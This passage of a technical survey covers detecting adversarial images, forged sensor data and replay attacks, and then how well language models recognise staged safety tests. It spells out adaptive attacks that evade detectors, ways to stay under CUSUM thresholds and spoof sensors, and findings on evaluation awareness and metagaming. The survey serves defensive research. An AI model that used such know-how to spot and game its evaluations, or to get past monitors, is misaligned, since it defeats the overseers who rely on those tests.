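Other detectors measure the network's internal activity. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much a change to a picture grows from one layer of the network to the next. Growth exceeded the normal range at some layer for 87.5% of attacks, but only 3.6% of harmless changes such as crops, flips and random noise. A detector in use never receives the original picture and can't make this comparison, so they trained small networks on genuine pictures to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from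 the last layer's output. Large reconstruction errors at a few layers suggest an attack. They combined this with a test of how stable the network's answer is when the picture changes slightly.

Another approach, which includes that stability test, is to alter the picture and compare the results. A slight blur or shift rarely changes a network's answer to a genuine photograph but may disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Some detectors attack the picture again. Many attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so their pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes. Morimoto and colleagues explain that changing the answer again therefore takes less effort than changing the answer for a genuine picture. An attacker who knows this can push the picture further past the boundary.

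### Attacks designed to evade the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they tested from seven papers. Even against an attacker who did not know about the detector, six were much less effective than researchers had believed. Two others caught about 98% of these attacks on handwritten digits. One used a second classifier to detect adversarial images, and the other added a class for them to the original classifier.

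Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector together. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an *adaptive attack*, and a common form is

minimise over δ: −L(x + δ, y) + λ × s(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the classifier's loss for the correct label, s is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evasion. If L and s are both differentiable, the attacker can compute the gradient of the whole expression by backpropagation and follow it using PGD.

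The attacker has to choose the expression well. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice often made a defence look much stronger than it was. To defeat the second classifier, they merged the two networks into one with an extra class, whose score was

(D + 1) × M

where M is the highest score of any ordinary class, and D is the detector's output, which is positive for pictures it considers adversarial. Suppose "cat" leads with a score of 8. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores only 4, so "cat" wins. A targeted attack that makes the merged network answer "cat" therefore fools the classifier and the detector at once. It succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than for an unprotected network. The extra-class detector did no better.

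These detectors are long out of date, but the experiment shows why a high detection rate on existing attacks proves little. A detector trained on the output of one attack may learn quirks of that attack that other adversarial images may not have. The detection rate then applies only to attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

### Tramèr's theorem

In principle, detecting adversarial images is not much easier than classifying them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

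Let f be a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust for a picture x with label y at distance ε if

f(x) = y, and f(u) is either y or "reject" for every u with d(x, u) ≤ ε

The condition f(x) = y excludes detectors that reject every input. The distance d can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), as L∞ and L2 do.

From f, Tramèr builds a classifier g that never rejects. Given a picture z, it works as follows:

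- If f accepts z, g gives the same answer as f.
- If f rejects z, g searches the pictures within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and gives f's answer for that picture. If there is none, g guesses.

Now suppose that f is robust for x at distance ε, and that an attacker changes x into z, with d(x, z) ≤ ε/2. If f accepts z, its answer must be y, because z is within ε of x. If f rejects z, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. The search may come across a different picture u first, but then

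d(x, u) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

f outputs only y or "reject" within ε of x. Since f accepted u, it output y, so g is correct in every case. This holds for every picture on which f is robust, so g is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of pictures as f is at ε.

The argument also applies to error-correcting codes, which protect messages from errors in transmission. Suppose the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. A receiver can detect up to four wrong digits, because it takes five to turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only up to two, by choosing the nearest valid message, so that 11000 becomes 00000. A clean picture is like a valid message and an adversarial picture is like a garbled one, and in both cases errors can be corrected only up to half the distance at which they can be detected.

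The converse also holds. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any other picture within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker changes a picture x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every picture within ε/2 of the result, including the one halfway between the result and x. But the halfway picture is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier always gives the right label, so this is impossible. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any genuine picture on which the classifier is not robust.

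### Twelve implausible claims

The classifier g is far too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine possible levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures to search. The theorem also doesn't show that good detectors are impossible. If robust classifiers exist, as human vision suggests, then robust detectors exist too.

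Tramèr uses the theorem to test whether claims about detection are plausible. The classifier g needs no more training data than the detector, only more computation each time it classifies a picture. Nobody knows how to use such computation to make classifiers much more robust, and the evidence suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of data. A claim to detect attacks at 8/255 therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim to classify pictures correctly under attacks at 4/255.

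Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes with an L2 size of up to 2.9, counting rejected attacks as successes. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best one had 30%. Another was reported to detect changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of a different class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace the digit with a different one. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

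Researchers can prove mathematically that some defences are robust, and the figures for these defences agree with the theorem. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to bounded changes to a single input. It does not cover stickers and patches, because a patch's size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it changes, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality.

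The proof also doesn't count against detectors that use other evidence. Suppose a detector compares the picture with a LiDAR measurement that the attacker cannot change. The proof still works if that measurement stays fixed, but the classifier it produces has the measurement too, so it would not be surprising if the classifier resisted changes to the picture. The same is true of a second picture taken from further along the road, if the attacker doesn't control that one either.

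A detector can also compare each new picture with earlier ones, because black-box attackers often send a model many nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector of this kind that two standard black-box attacks never evaded. An adaptive attack succeeded, but only by adding a great deal of noise. This approach offers no protection against a transfer attack, which can succeed with a single picture.

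Greater computing power may help the attacker as well as the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that when an attacker's resources exceed the defender's by a quadratic factor, every learnable classification task has either a defence or attacks that fool every defender in a given class. The proof does not establish which of the two applies to photographs.

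### Detectors since 2025

Recent detectors still do far worse under adaptive attack. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the detector of Yun and colleagues had an *AUC* between 96% and almost 100% against standard attacks. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial picture as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 50%. They then attacked the classifier and detector together at 8/255, with the detector set to reject 5% of genuine pictures. The system correctly classified or rejected only 21–23% of the pictures that the classifier had got right before the attack. Under a different adaptive attack, that figure was 34% for their detector and zero for four older ones.

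The same detector did much better with an adversarially trained classifier, which kept 93% of such pictures safe. That figure leaves out pictures the classifier got wrong even when unaltered, and genuine pictures the detector rejected. If the classifier labels 87% of unaltered pictures correctly, as Mądry and colleagues' did, about 76% of all pictures are safe. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison scored 79% against alterations up to half as large, so the result is plausible. Most of the improvement evidently comes from the classifier's training.

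Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a detector against adaptive attacks from the beginning. It is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the correct label to pictures designed to fool both. The system rejects a picture if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%:

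| Pictures | Four standard detectors, L∞ attack | Verifier, L∞ attack | Verifier, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97–99% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | almost 100% | 51% | 38% |

The verifier had trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The L2 limit of 3.0 is looser for small pictures, allowing an average change of about 14/255 on CIFAR-10 but only about 5/255 on STL-10's larger photographs at their original size. This may explain why the results differ so much. Without training on adaptive attacks, the verifier stopped almost no attacks on CIFAR-10. That training makes it essentially an adversarially trained classifier, with the usual loss of ordinary accuracy (86%, compared with the original network's 93%). Tramèr's theorem would lead one to expect this, because the detector improved by becoming better at robust classification.

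Using a vision-language model helps somewhat in recognising adversarial images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare a picture with 70 general descriptions and examine the pattern of similarities, including how it changes when they shift or blur the picture slightly. Their detectors had an AUC of 91–99.9% on the types of attack each was trained on. Against attacks designed to account for the detector, the AUC averaged 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10.

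Detecting an attack can also be easier than undoing it. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) describes a defence that estimates the direction in which an attack has moved a picture's embedding, then uses that direction to correct the answer. About 81% of adaptive adversarial pictures still exceeded its detection threshold, but the attack had made the estimated direction point away from the right class. An attacker who only needs a wrong final answer has little reason to avoid the threshold, so an attack aimed at the detector might be detected less often.

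Many researchers still test detectors only on attacks that aren't designed to evade them. The attacks in *VoteAlign* (2026) target only the classifier, and the detector then scores the finished images. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses FGSM, PGD and other existing attacks. Even results on fixed attacks can be fragile. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) reports that an older detector's excellent results, when retested, turned out to depend on fine-tuning one setting. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly blames weak testing for the field's slow progress even on small perturbations.

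### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert work because each defence may need a different one, but AI agents can now do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published defences, including detectors, and tests whether language models can break them. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures that stay within a set limit on how much each may change. It first gets the defended model to run, then makes the whole calculation differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends the attack to PGD. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its ordinary level.

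In the early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 defences. Of its 40 failures, 29 came in the first two steps, before it had launched any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the programming library TensorFlow. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old research code rather than the strength of the defences. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that several agents together broke 37% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. Together, the agents broke 87% of a separate set that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises.

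Those models date from 2025, and current agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent wrote new algorithms for attacking language models, and they outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes that any new defence should at least have to survive attacks of this kind. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the altered images through the defence, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the agent may only have failed to get the code running.

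## Can a system tell forged sensor data from genuine data?

An adversarial image usually contains traces of the calculation that produced it, which a detector can look for. Forged sensor data may contain no such traces, because a good forger tries to reproduce exactly what the sensor would output in front of a real object. The chance of detecting the forgery then depends on how closely it matches real output and on what else the system can check.

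### What no observer can do

Suppose a sensor outputs a measurement m and the system has to decide whether someone forged it. By Bayes' rule,

P(forged | m) ÷ P(genuine | m) = [P(forged) ÷ P(genuine)] × [P(m | forged) ÷ P(m | genuine)]

The left side is the odds of forgery given the measurement. It equals the *prior odds*, which are the odds before the measurement arrived, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the measurement is if forged than if genuine.

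Suppose the prior odds that the data is forged are 1 to 1,000. A measurement that is 50 times as probable under forgery raises them to 1 to 20. A measurement that is equally probable either way leaves them at 1 to 1,000 for any observer who applies Bayes' rule correctly, however intelligent. Intelligence can still help in other ways. An observer who knows that the map has no junction here starts from different prior odds. One who understands the sensor better may know of a difference between forged and genuine data that others miss, if one exists.

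Most forgeries are imperfect, so it helps to measure how far they fall short. The *total variation distance* between forged and genuine data is

TV = ½ × Σ |P(m | forged) − P(m | genuine)|, summed over all possible measurements

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same measurement. Take a sensor with only three possible readings:

| Reading | Probability if genuine | Probability if forged |
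|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Here TV = ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. If forged and genuine data are equally common, the best strategy is to choose whichever explanation makes the reading more probable. This goes wrong with a probability equal to half the sum of the smaller entries in each row, ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. The smaller entries always add up to 1 − TV, so in general

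least possible error = (1 − TV) ÷ 2

Any detector that gets one reading from this sensor will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Small flaws add up

A system rarely has to decide after one reading. If the readings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the *nat*, and the average evidence in one forged reading is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

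D = Σ P(m | forged) × ln[P(m | forged) ÷ P(m | genuine)]

For the three-valued sensor, D is about 0.12 nats per reading. If the system started at even odds, eighty readings would give about 10 nats, or odds of roughly 22,000 to 1 (e¹⁰).

Much smaller flaws also become detectable as measurements accumulate. Suppose a LiDAR's distances have a random error of about 10 centimetres, and the forged ones are on average 4.5 millimetres too long. The evidence in one measurement is the squared shift divided by twice the squared random error, or 0.001 nats, which changes the odds by a tenth of one percent. Yet 10,000 independent measurements again provide about 10 nats. The total varies by chance, typically by four or five nats in either direction, but it would favour the wrong conclusion only about once in 80 attempts.

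This makes long deceptions much harder than short ones, but only if the system knows the genuine sensor's behaviour very precisely and the sensor's errors are independent. If heat shifts the LiDAR's mounting by 4.5 millimetres, the same calculation will classify its genuine data as forged. Sensors also tend to repeat their errors, so 10,000 measurements in quick succession may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

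The forger can also improve, and if the average error fell to 0.2 millimetres, the best possible detector would still be wrong more than 45% of the time after 10,000 measurements.

### Do the measurements obey physics?

Nobody can specify the exact probabilities of a real vehicle's sensor readings, so engineers check whether the readings contradict physics. For example, if a drone's rotors are lifting it evenly, its sensors should not report that it is sliding sideways at 20 metres a second.

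Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, built a detector on this idea for a drone and a small robot car. For the drone they used the twelve standard equations of a quadcopter's flight. Its mass, its arm length and a few other constants differ from model to model, so they estimated these once from recorded flights. In the air, the software predicts each sensor's next reading from the rotor commands and earlier data, and calculates the difference r between the reading and the prediction. It then keeps a running score, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"):

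new score = max(0, old score + |r| − b)

The constant b allows for ordinary errors, so the score stays near zero in normal flight. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold τ. With b = 0.5 and τ = 3, a sensor that is always off by 0.8 adds 0.3 to the score with each reading and triggers the alarm at the eleventh.

In one test, the detector detected false GPS data after 0.2 seconds. In another, it took 0.1 seconds to detect a false camera image that shifted the line the car was following by half a metre. It caught nearly all attacks on the drone's gyroscope, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. An older method, which used simpler equations and reset its score every three seconds, had a false-alarm rate of about 40% when it caught as many attacks.

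An attacker who knows the equations and the settings can stay just below the threshold. In the example, one reading that is off by 3.5 raises the score to exactly 3, and after that every reading can be off by 0.5 without triggering the alarm. Quinonez and colleagues accept that they cannot detect this attack, so they measure how much damage it does. When they attacked the altitude reading for 20 seconds, a drone with the older detector crashed. With their detector, the drone's height changed slowly and returned to normal after the attack.

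Better equations would allow a smaller b and leave the attacker less room to forge data. Some room would always remain, because a drone whose motion was perfectly predictable would not need sensors. The equations also have to account for everything that acts on the drone. In simulation, a sudden gust of wind caused false alarms until the researchers added a wind sensor.

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks the vehicle's surroundings as well as its motion. The software picks out distinctive points in successive camera images, such as the corner of a window, and calculates their positions in three dimensions. It then predicts where each point should appear in the next image, given the car's reported movement. If a spoofed GPS signal indicates that the car has moved two metres to the left, but the window has not moved to the right in the image, the prediction fails. Related checks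 flag objects that appear from nowhere, or that flicker between one class and another because an attack works only from some angles. The method detected every type of attack in the tests, in under 100 milliseconds and without a graphics processor. But it uses the camera images as its reference, so an attacker who replaced the whole video with a consistent film of a different road would presumably go undetected, provided the film matched the car's movements.

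A consistency check may also be weaker than its design suggests. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested published detectors for industrial plants, such as waterworks, with artificial sensor data that broke the usual relations between sensors or between one moment and the next. One detector should have caught data that were inconsistent over time, but it missed plain random noise. Another raised no alarm when sensors contradicted each other. A detector that checked both kinds of relation together withstood the attacks.

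### Do the sensors agree?

Comparing sensors makes forgery harder, because forged data from one sensor has to agree with the data from the others. If a forger adds a fake car to the LiDAR data, the car should also appear in the camera's image and reflect radar. If the sensors' errors are independent, the evidence from each one adds up, just as it does over time.

Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed, only 4 had been tested against a system that combines several sensors. Many attacks that succeed against a single sensor may therefore not work on a real car.

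However, combining sensors (*sensor fusion*) is not the same as checking whether they agree. A standard way to combine two estimates of position is to take an average in which each counts in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty. Suppose a spoofed GPS signal places the car 2 metres left of its true position, with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, and the LiDAR has the position right, with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres. Their weights are 4 and 100, so the combined estimate is off by only

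(4 × 2 + 100 × 0) ÷ 104 ≈ 0.08 metres

On a featureless stretch of road, the LiDAR's uncertainty might rise to 1 metre. Its weight would then fall to 1, and the error would grow to 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 metres, enough to put the car in another lane. The two sensors disagree by 2 metres in both cases, but the calculation triggers no alarm.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, exploited such moments by spoofing GPS alone. With at most half a day of preparation, they found attack settings that worked more than 80% of the time on average against positioning software that combines GPS with other sensors. A separate check for disagreement between sensors might have stopped some of these attacks, but it would have to allow for the large disagreements that occur without an attack when one sensor's readings are uncertain.

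Attackers can also make forged data consistent with the data from other sensors. A single camera image shows the direction of a car much better than its distance, so an attacker can add false LiDAR points 15 metres away in the same direction as a real car 40 metres away. The camera image also shows a car in that direction, so the data from the two sensors seem consistent. Khan and colleagues cite a "frustum attack" of this type, named after the region of space that one part of an image covers. In a simulation of their own, they forged the data of both sensors at once, using an infrared laser for the camera and false echoes for the LiDAR, and created a phantom object that the combined system detected with high confidence. Aligning the two forgeries would be considerably harder on a moving car than in a simulation.

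A car can also compare its sensor data with data from other vehicles. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) had cars share their LiDAR scans. Current spoofing equipment can target only one LiDAR at a time, so the false points don't appear in the neighbours' scans. In simulation, the method identified each type of attack correctly and located the area the car should avoid. It assumes there is at most one attack, a neighbour has a suitable view, and the neighbour's scan is genuine. Accepting scans by radio also gives attackers a new way to send the car false data.

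### How many sensors can an attacker control?

If sensors disagree, the system still has to work out which are right. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved to what extent a system can do this if its state changes by a known linear rule (*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, 2012).

The system has N sensors. An attacker controls up to q of them, always the same ones, and can make them output anything. The system doesn't know which they are. It can always recover the true state if, and only if, the following holds:

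for any two different states, more than 2q sensors would output different readings at some point during the observation

There are only N sensors, so q must be less than N/2, and an attacker who controls half the sensors or more can always prevent reliable recovery. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of false sensors below half.

Suppose five thermometers in one room read 20, 20, 20, 35 and 35 degrees, and at most two are false. The temperature must be 20, because 35 would require three false readings. If four thermometers read 20, 20, 35 and 35, either temperature would require two false readings, so the data don't favour either one. The proof of the general result works the same way. If an attacker can corrupt q sensors, and 2q or fewer sensors distinguish two states, the attacker can make half of those sensors output what they would in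 the other state. The readings then fit both states.

A system's ability to correct false readings of a quantity depends on how many of its sensors respond to that quantity. A car with ten sensors cannot correct even one false reading about its lane if only two of them can distinguish the left lane from the right.

A system needs fewer genuine readings to detect forged data than to correct it. If four of five thermometers give a forged reading of 35 degrees and the fifth reads 20, the system can still detect that something is wrong from the disagreement. Tramèr's theorem on adversarial images relies on the same difference between detecting and correcting errors. If all five readings are forged and agree, there is no disagreement to detect, which is why Quinonez and colleagues exclude attacks on every sensor at once.

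The theorem assumes exact measurements without noise, and finding the false sensors can require searching a huge number of combinations. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that works under stricter conditions. Outside knowledge can break a tie, for example if the room's heater cannot reach 35 degrees. The more serious practical problem is that one attack may compromise many sensors. If ten sensors send their data through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer can forge the data from all ten.

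### Testing the sensors by acting

All these methods compare data the system already receives, and they can fail completely against an attacker who plays back old data. In a *replay attack*, the attacker records a plant's sensors during normal operation, then feeds the recording to the control room while sabotaging the machinery. An abstract by Bruno Sinopoli for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this to intruders who replay a security video during a break-in. The recording consists of real measurements, so it obeys physics and the readings from different sensors agree. Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking*, note that replayed data are statistically correct and can get past traditional detectors. If the plant normally runs steadily, the readings are about as likely during a replay attack as during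 normal operation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, proposed a way to distinguish live sensor data from a replayed recording. The controller adds a small random signal, called a *watermark*, to its commands. For example, it might open a valve slightly more or less than necessary, by an amount nobody could predict. Live sensors respond to the current watermark, but a recording contains the effects of an old one.

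In a simple version, let wₜ be the watermark at time t, and let rₜ be the difference between the sensor's reading and what the controller would expect without a watermark. Then

live data: rₜ = c × wₜ + noise

replayed data: rₜ = c × (old watermark) + noise

where c is how strongly the plant responds. The system multiplies each rₜ by the current wₜ and averages the results. With live data the average approaches c times the watermark's variance, and with replayed data it approaches zero.

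The watermark can be faint because evidence accumulates over many readings. If its effect on the readings is a tenth as large as the noise, each replayed reading provides about 0.005 nats of evidence, so 2,000 independent readings provide the same 10 nats as before. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) accumulates this evidence by combining a watermark with the running score that Quinonez and colleagues use. The watermark makes the plant run a little less smoothly, even when no one is attacking it. A stronger watermark makes attacks detectable sooner but disturbs the plant more.

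The watermark fails if the attacker can read the controller's commands and knows how the plant responds to them, because the attacker can then calculate the current watermark's effect and add it to the forged data. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe a countermeasure, the "moving target", in which the defender keeps changing how the system behaves so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

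Sensors that emit their own signal, such as LiDAR and radar, allow a more direct test. A defence called PyCRA switches the emitter off at random moments. Genuine echoes then disappear, but a forged signal may continue, which reveals the attack. The pulse fingerprints of newer LiDARs are a related test.

In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) showed how to get around PyCRA. The attacker watches the sensor's emitter and stops transmitting as soon as the emitter does. If the sensor takes its next sample one millisecond after switching off the emitter, an attacker who reacts within a tenth of a millisecond has already stopped, and the sensor finds nothing unusual. The researchers used a cheap microcontroller and a few crude components to do this to a medical drop counter, a device that measures the flow of an infusion. Sampling fast enough to catch the attacker would require impractically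 high rates.

A system can therefore overcome the limit on passive observers by acting, because its actions change which data arrive. This works only if the attacker cannot work out the right response in time. A plant can make that harder by keeping its random commands secret, but a sensor that broadcasts its challenge reveals it to any attacker nearby.

### What a signature proves

Cryptography can protect data between the sensor and the model. A camera with a signing chip holds a secret number, its *private key*. The camera reduces each picture to a short code, called a *hash*, and uses the key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching *public key* can check the signature, and changing even one pixel makes the check fail. The maker issues a certificate that links the public key to a genuine camera. An attacker who inserts a false video from a virtual camera cannot sign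 it without the private key.

In the earlier formula m = s(w), a valid signature is evidence that the measurement m came from a particular device. It doesn't show what the scene w was or whether the sensor worked normally. A camera pointed at a screen will sign an accurate picture of the screen, and a LiDAR that receives an attacker's laser pulses will sign the false distances. An old measurement also keeps its valid signature, so each message needs a signed time or a fresh random number to rule out replay. This is not enough for satellite positioning, because an attacker can change the computed position by rebroadcasting authentic signals with a delay, without altering the message.

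The device can also sign data that its sensor didn't capture. In 2025 Nikon added signatures to its Z6III camera using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from. A user discovered that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could take an unsigned picture from the memory card, combine it with a new exposure, and sign the result. Nikon suspended the service that September and revoked the certificates it had issued. The cryptography had worked correctly, but the certificates were no longer good evidence even for genuine photographs that people had signed with them.

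### Why most alarms may be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that it catches 99% of forged camera frames, gives a false alarm on 1% of genuine ones, and that one frame in 100,000 is forged. Out of ten million frames:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Forged | 100 | 99 |
| Genuine | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

Forged data triggered only 99 of the 100,098 alarms, or about one in 1,000. Bayes' rule gives the same result, since the alarm's likelihood ratio of 99% ÷ 1% = 99 raises the odds of forgery from 1:99,999 to only about 1:1,010. At thirty frames a second, the car would have about 18 false alarms a minute.

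Published detectors can do worse than this example. *That Person Moves Like A Car* describes a detector that compares an object's label with how it moves, and flags a "person" who moves like a car. It catches 99% of attacks, including ones designed to evade it, with a false alarm rate of 5%. This is a strong result for the field, but if attacks were as rare as in the example, at one in 100,000, only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real.

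Waiting for several alarms helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Three alarms in a row have a likelihood ratio of 99³, or about 970,000, which raises the odds that the alarm is real to almost 10 to 1, and waiting for them takes only a tenth of a second. But false alarms tend to come in groups. A gust of wind that upsets one prediction can upset the next hundred too, so three alarms may be little better than one. Forged frames also come in groups, because an attack usually lasts longer than one frame, so a detector that considers whole episodes can do better than the figures in the table.

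The harm false alarms do depends on how the system responds to them. A car can respond to eighteen alarms a minute by comparing its camera with its LiDAR, but it can't make an emergency stop each time. An attacker might trigger alarms on purpose, to stop the car or to persuade its operators to switch the detector off.

Searches for real attacks face the same difficulty. Strohmeier (2024) and his co-authors statistically checked the positions that aircraft broadcast, using eight months of data from a network of volunteers' receivers. They found anomalous flights but no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing. A faulty transmitter or a badly set clock can also produce an impossible position, and where such faults are far more common than attacks, most anomalies will come from faults.

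## Can present AI models tell a staged situation from a real one?

Developers can't wait for a real opportunity to see whether a language model would sabotage its work, so they stage one. In Petri, an open-source testing tool, a second language model plays the user and writes the result of every command the tested model runs. If the tested model opens a file that doesn't exist, the second model makes up plausible contents. These messages and tool results are forged inputs, and a model that takes them for real has been deceived. The tester also controls every channel the model has, while few attackers could control every sensor on a car. Tests of language models are therefore some of the best evidence of how well a current system notices that everything it perceives is forged.

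### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures it in two ways. Unprompted awareness means that the model raises the possibility of a test without being asked, in its answers or its written reasoning. Prompted awareness is how well the model tells tests from real use when asked. The first measure misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down, and the second includes differences that the model might never have looked for on its own.

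Cues that a situation is staged can come from the task or from the environment. A request to make another AI less inclined to preserve itself sounds like a test, however realistic the files are. A request to fix a bug doesn't sound like a test, but an implausibly convenient tool result may reveal that it is one. Task cues weaken a test less if the same request would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

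To test the realism of the environment alone, Souly and colleagues took records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used an improved version of Petri to stage the same tasks. Anthropic models from 2025 then compared a real record with a staged one and tried to identify the staged one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at recognizing the tests that the institute cared about, which offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Across the institute's test scenarios, the preview model mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

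### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoided inventing the situation by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the model under test write the next reply. This resembles a replay attack on a power plant, because the recorded messages are genuine and only the claim that they are live is false.

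One comparison of GPT-5.2 in real use and in traditional tests used three measures. One of these was "metagaming", the model's reasoning about how its work will be overseen or graded.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
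| The model engages in metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Traditional tests were easy to recognise mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The 5.38% are false alarms, largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

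The replayed conversations contained hardly any signs of forgery, so even a perfect interpreter would have done little better than GPT-5.2. The model's low rates on them don't mean that it is bad at spotting forgeries.

Replay becomes harder once the model runs commands, because it requires results that were never recorded. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees to test a language model that simulates such results. A second model, the judge, saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulation in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had no extra resources. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could use the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. That is almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that this judge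 found no useful difference. Both models were based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might still find one.

Recorded conversations also contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that testers most want to examine, so testers still have to invent those. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made invented tests more realistic by using feedback from a copy of the tested model. At every step, the testing model drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. The copy criticises each draft and the testing model revises it. After two such rounds, the copy picks the version that seems most like real use. This is much like an adaptive attack on an image detector, except that the detector is the model's own judgement.

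The tested model then compared each finished test with a real conversation. The table shows how often it judged the test more realistic, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart:

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 still identified the test 94% of the time. However, the comparison made the tests easier to detect, because the real conversations came from a public collection of chats and the tests were designed to provoke misconduct. The model could often have told them apart by the task alone. Revision also made the tests drift from what they were meant to examine, which suggests that some of the realism came from making the situation more ordinary.

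### Telling a model that it is in real use

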